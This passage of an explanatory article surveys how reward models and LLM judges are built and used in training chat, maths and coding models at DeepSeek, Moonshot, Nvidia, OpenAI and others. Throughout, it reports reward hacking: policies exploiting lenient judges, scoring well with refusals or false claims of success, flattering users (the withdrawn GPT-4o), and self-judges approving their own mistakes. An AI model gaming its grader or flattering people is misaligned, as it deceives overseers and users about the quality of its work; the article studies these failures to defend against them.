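Refreshing a judge means collecting the policy's latest answers, labelling them and training the judge again. This should help with the main cause of over-optimisation, which is that the policy's answers no longer resemble the judge's training data. But the labeller has to be able to recognise the trick. If gpt-oss-120b had relabelled the refusals, it would have confirmed their high scores.

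Liu and colleagues did try a simpler form of refreshing. They rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing the policy's earlier tricks, and the policy found a new one. They propose training judges on misleading answers next. In a survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and judge that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This warning is part of a general hypothesis and still needs direct tests.

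### Adding checks that the policy cannot talk its way past

Rule-based checks have better experimental support. In controlled tests of Yu and colleagues' system for questions about images, fewer failed answers wrongly received credit when programs checked the criteria with definite answers. Overall scoring accuracy did not fall.

Showing the judge only text, without the image, helped as well. A judge that could see the image might work out the right answer itself and give credit for it even when the policy had not stated it. The system also gives zero reward to answers that get stuck in repetition or mix languages, however well they meet the other criteria.

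The mixed reward gave better policies than rewards based only on checking the final answer. Across three training sets, it raised the average over 15 benchmarks by between 0.8 and 1.7 points:

| Training set | Final-answer checks only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, so they do not show how the policies behaved when training went on too long. Yu and colleagues report, however, that late overfitting was worse with final-answer checks alone.

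A language model still has to score qualities that no program can check, such as the tone of a letter, and the policy can learn to exploit errors in those scores.

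## Where developers use each form

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, made the scalar reward model a standard part of training chat models. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, then trained a Bradley–Terry model on rankings of the fine-tuned model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. It then used PPO to train the policy against that reward model on another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

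InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models was unstable and took more compute. People still preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. One scalar model scored every kind of request, even those with answers a program could have checked, such as a loan balance.

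### DeepSeek-R1 restricts the scalar model

By January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, developers had switched to rules for much of this work. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. It left out learned reward models because it expected the model to exploit them during a large training run, and because retraining them would use more compute.

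For R1 itself, DeepSeek added two scalar models to cover general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe, so this was not a Bradley–Terry model.

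DeepSeek also limited how long the policy trained against these models. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used the preference rewards only in the final 400. When the policy trained on these rewards for longer, it began to hack them. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests.

### DeepSeek-V4 drops scalar models

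*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different design for two later models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Rule-based verifiers and test cases still suit tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. It prepares training data with rubrics and uses a generative reward model to evaluate the policy's attempts.

That reward model is the policy itself. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to write answers and to judge them. Because the judge is trained this way and draws on the model's reasoning, it is a thinking evaluator rather than a plain generative critic. *DeepSeek-V4* does not give the formula for the judging reward, but the design uses a small set of human annotations, so the judge is presumably rewarded for agreeing with them.

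The judge affects the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, using GRPO. It then merges more than ten of these specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The merged model writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists, now its teachers, give to each token. The loss is

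$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

where *π* is the merged model, *π_i* is a teacher and *w_i* is that teacher's weight. This stage has no reward model, and it replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek used for V3.2. If a specialist has learned to please a lenient judge, the merged model may copy the habit. But it has no opportunity to search for further flaws in the judge.

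### The case for and against judging oneself

A policy that judges its own answers may approve its own mistakes. Suppose it answers the loan question eight times, using simple interest in six answers and compounding correctly in two. If it makes the same mistake when judging, it gives the six wrong answers a reward of 1 and the two right ones 0. GRPO then gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and each right one −1.73, so training makes the mistake more common. A separate judge could make the same mistake, especially if it learned from similar data, but a judge with the same weights as the policy almost certainly will.

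DeepSeek argues that the policy's reasoning makes it a better judge, because the skill it uses to solve hard problems also helps it check answers. It describes the resulting scores as "highly robust". It also says the design outperforms the conventional approach with only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply what it learns from them to other complex tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports no ablation comparing the self-judge with a scalar model, a separate judge, or a version not trained to judge, so the contribution of each part of this design is unknown.

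Another advantage of the design is that the judge changes along with the policy, so the policy's latest answers should be more familiar to it than to a judge frozen at the start. Developers also don't have to run a second large model. And a good rubric can supply what the policy lacks. If the loan rubric gives the balance as $2,393.36, the judge only has to compare two numbers. The danger is greatest when the rubric doesn't include the answer and the judge has to work out whether the calculation is correct.

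A judge that keeps changing makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score could come from better answers or more lenient grading. Shan and Shao similarly warn that systems that update rubrics and policies together risk feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator.

### Kimi's critic learns from checkable answers

Moonshot AI had the policy judge itself when training Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model compares its answers in pairs and ranks them using several rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity, and Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

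Another set of rubrics is meant to prevent reward hacking. Under these rubrics, an answer must not begin by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. The second rule would forbid the claims of success that a policy learned to add when it was trained against Rubric-ARM.

Moonshot also uses checkable tasks to correct the critic throughout training. When K2 answers a question with a known solution, the result helps to update its judging as well as its answers. On the loan question, the known answer would correct a critic that preferred simple interest. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement on tasks without a correct answer too. This is plausible for factual criteria, but learning to recognise a wrong balance may not help much in judging the tone of a letter.

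Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and favour a single clear answer.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends generative reward models beyond conversation to agents that write code, search for information or create artifacts. Rules still supply the reward for tasks with verifiable solutions. The generative models add finer judgements about qualities such as level of detail or the appearance of an artifact. Moonshot uses different rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy cannot adapt to a single set of preferences.

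K2.5 also works with images, where programs can often give partial credit. If the policy has to outline an object, its reward depends on how much its outline overlaps with the correct one. If it has to read text in an image, its reward depends on how many characters it would need to change to match the correct text. For synthetic visual puzzles, Moonshot uses the older Kimi K2 as the verifier.

### Separate judges for GLM-5 and Nemotron

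In 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5, combined rules, outcome reward models that return a score, and generative reward models in its general reinforcement learning. According to Z.ai, outcome models give steadier scores and make training efficient, but policies can exploit them more easily than generative models, whose scores vary more.

Nvidia used a separate judge to train Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with about 30 billion parameters released in December 2025. The judge is based on Qwen3 and has 235 billion parameters. Nvidia trained it with GRPO to reason about two answers, score each for helpfulness and state how strongly it prefers one to the other, which makes it a thinking evaluator. Nvidia used the judge for general conversation and relied on verifiable rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code.

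The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. Nvidia arranges them in a circle and has the judge compare each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 judgements, but an average answer can do well if both its neighbours are poor.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed

The leading American companies have published much less about their recent models. OpenAI's most detailed account is of deliberative alignment, a safety training method for its o-series reasoning models that it described in December 2024. A judge model is given OpenAI's written safety rules and scores the policy's answers against them. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hides the policy's reasoning from the judge, because rewarding that reasoning could teach the policy to write deceptive reasoning.

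In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and it later disclosed a little about how it trains models for ordinary conversation. It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not say what kind of reward model produced the main signal.

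In Constitutional AI, an early method that Anthropic described in detail in 2022, a language model compared answers using written principles, and a scalar reward model learned from its choices. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses a newer constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, but did not say what kind of reward model learns from them. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5's training combined verifiable rewards with generative rewards from models, but gave few details.

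These accounts show that leading companies use written principles and generative judges, but not how large the judges are, how often the judges make mistakes, or whether they use tools. The fuller reports from Chinese developers and Nvidia may therefore give a distorted picture of the industry.

### Matching the form to the task

The documented recipes mostly agree on how to divide the work between programs and models.

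| Task | What programs check | What models judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and writing | Explicit limits, such as length | Helpfulness, relevance and tone, usually with a generative judge |
| Mathematics | The final answer | Usually nothing further |
| Written proofs | The proof, if it is in a formal language | Whether an informal proof is complete and rigorous |
| Coding agents | Tests | Instruction following and other qualities that tests miss |
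| Research | Short answers, if the correct one is known | Long reports, using criteria written for the task |

### Chat and writing

Generative judges suit conversation because developers can change the criteria in words. If a policy starts to flatter users, developers can add a rule against it, whereas a scalar model would need new comparison data to learn the same preference. But GLM-5's recipe suggests that scalar scores are still useful where steadiness and speed matter.

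For Kimi K2, Moonshot uses programs to check explicit limits, such as length, and a model to judge instructions that need more interpretation. Moonshot separately checks answers for false claims that they follow the instructions.

Customer service is easier to judge than most conversation because the developer can specify what the customer needs. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes a model for business tasks, turns each request into a numbered list of questions. A judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agent has resolved each question, and the reward is based on these verdicts. Salesforce designed the reward to favour using the right tool over merely sounding helpful.

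A single frozen model simulates the customer, judges the result and, when no real system is available, simulates the tools. This is convenient, but the model may repeat the same error in different roles. For example, if it wrongly confirms a refund while simulating a tool, it may also accept that confirmation when judging the result.

### Mathematics and proofs

Rules remain the usual choice for mathematics problems with a final answer. But the conclusion of a proof is usually given in the question, so checking the last line doesn't show whether the proof is correct. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify every step, but most proofs are in ordinary mathematical language and need a judge that can follow the argument.

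DeepSeek trained a judge for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, that reports flaws in mathematical proofs and scores them. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a serious flaw. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for scores close to those of human experts. The judge could get the right score while inventing flaws, so a second model checks whether the flaws it reports are real.

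The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward depends on both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the assessment, so reporting a flaw earns more than omitting it. This is another form of self-judging, but a separate thinking evaluator checks the policy's assessment. DeepSeek later used the same data and reward method to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

### Coding agents

Tests provide most of the reward for coding agents. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected bug reports and code changes from GitHub and built environments to run each project's tests. Its system could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once. Such a system takes a lot of engineering, but the reward depends on what the code does.

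Tests are less informative about work that people will look at or maintain. A web page may load correctly but have an unreadable layout, and a program may work but ignore the user's request to keep an existing function. K2.5 therefore uses generative reward models in addition to verified signals, so tests still limit the reward for a program that looks convincing but doesn't work.

Replacing the tests with an agentive evaluator, as *Dockerless* does, is still mainly a research idea. The major developers continue to describe tests when they write about their coding models.

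### Research reports

Developers can use rules to reward search tasks with short, known answers, but they need rubrics for long research reports, which have no single correct text. For DR Tulu, an open research model, the Allen Institute for AI generated criteria using search results and revised them as the policy improved. New criteria can reward facts or penalise tricks that the policy has only recently learned. Revising the criteria risks the drift that Shan and Shao describe, because later scores may measure something different from earlier ones.

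### Agentive evaluators in use

There is little public evidence that developers use agentive evaluators to train their main models. The most important possible example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July 2026. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot used reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. Its agents work in sandboxes that preserve their state, so both programs and a judge could inspect the results.

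Tim Rots, a programmer who wrote an independent implementation of *Kimi K3*, lists "an agentic generative reward model" as part of the training method. This suggests that Moonshot has gone beyond the critics it used for K2.5. Rots also lists nine specialists for different domains and levels of effort, and a distillation stage with several teachers, like the one in DeepSeek-V4. He has not run reinforcement learning with his version, so his work is not evidence of how well the evaluator performs.

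OpenReward, AgentV-RL and VAGEN are research prototypes that their developers tested on benchmarks or in small training experiments. Good results in those tests do not mean that anyone uses these systems to train a major model.

Benchmark scores give developers little reason to switch from judges that only reason to agentive evaluators. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of evaluators that use tools or work in several stages, finds that they have no consistent advantage. TIR-Judge is the only agentive system that clearly beats the reasoning models on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, strong reasoning models equal or slightly exceed the best agentive system, though both benchmarks give an evaluator little to inspect.

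### Filtering data and choosing answers

Developers also use judges to select examples for fine-tuning. To teach Kimi K2 to use tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Language models played the users, and a simulator or a real environment returned the results of tool calls. A judge checked each attempt against a rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

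Developers have used scalar models this way for longer. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and used a reward model to choose the best one for fine-tuning. Nvidia used a scalar model to filter conversations for Nemotron-4 340B. More than 98% of the examples in that model's post-training were synthetic. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses its safety judge to filter examples as well as to supply rewards.

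A judge's mistake is usually less dangerous in filtering than in reinforcement learning. If the judge accepts a few polished answers with the wrong loan balance, those answers enter the training set, but the policy does not receive repeated feedback that would help it find more of the judge's weaknesses. Developers can also inspect the selected examples before training on them.

Developers can justify using much more computation per problem when choosing among finished answers than during training. In its most intensive tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs of a problem and assessed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments. It then refined the most promising proofs and repeated the process. With this method, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students.
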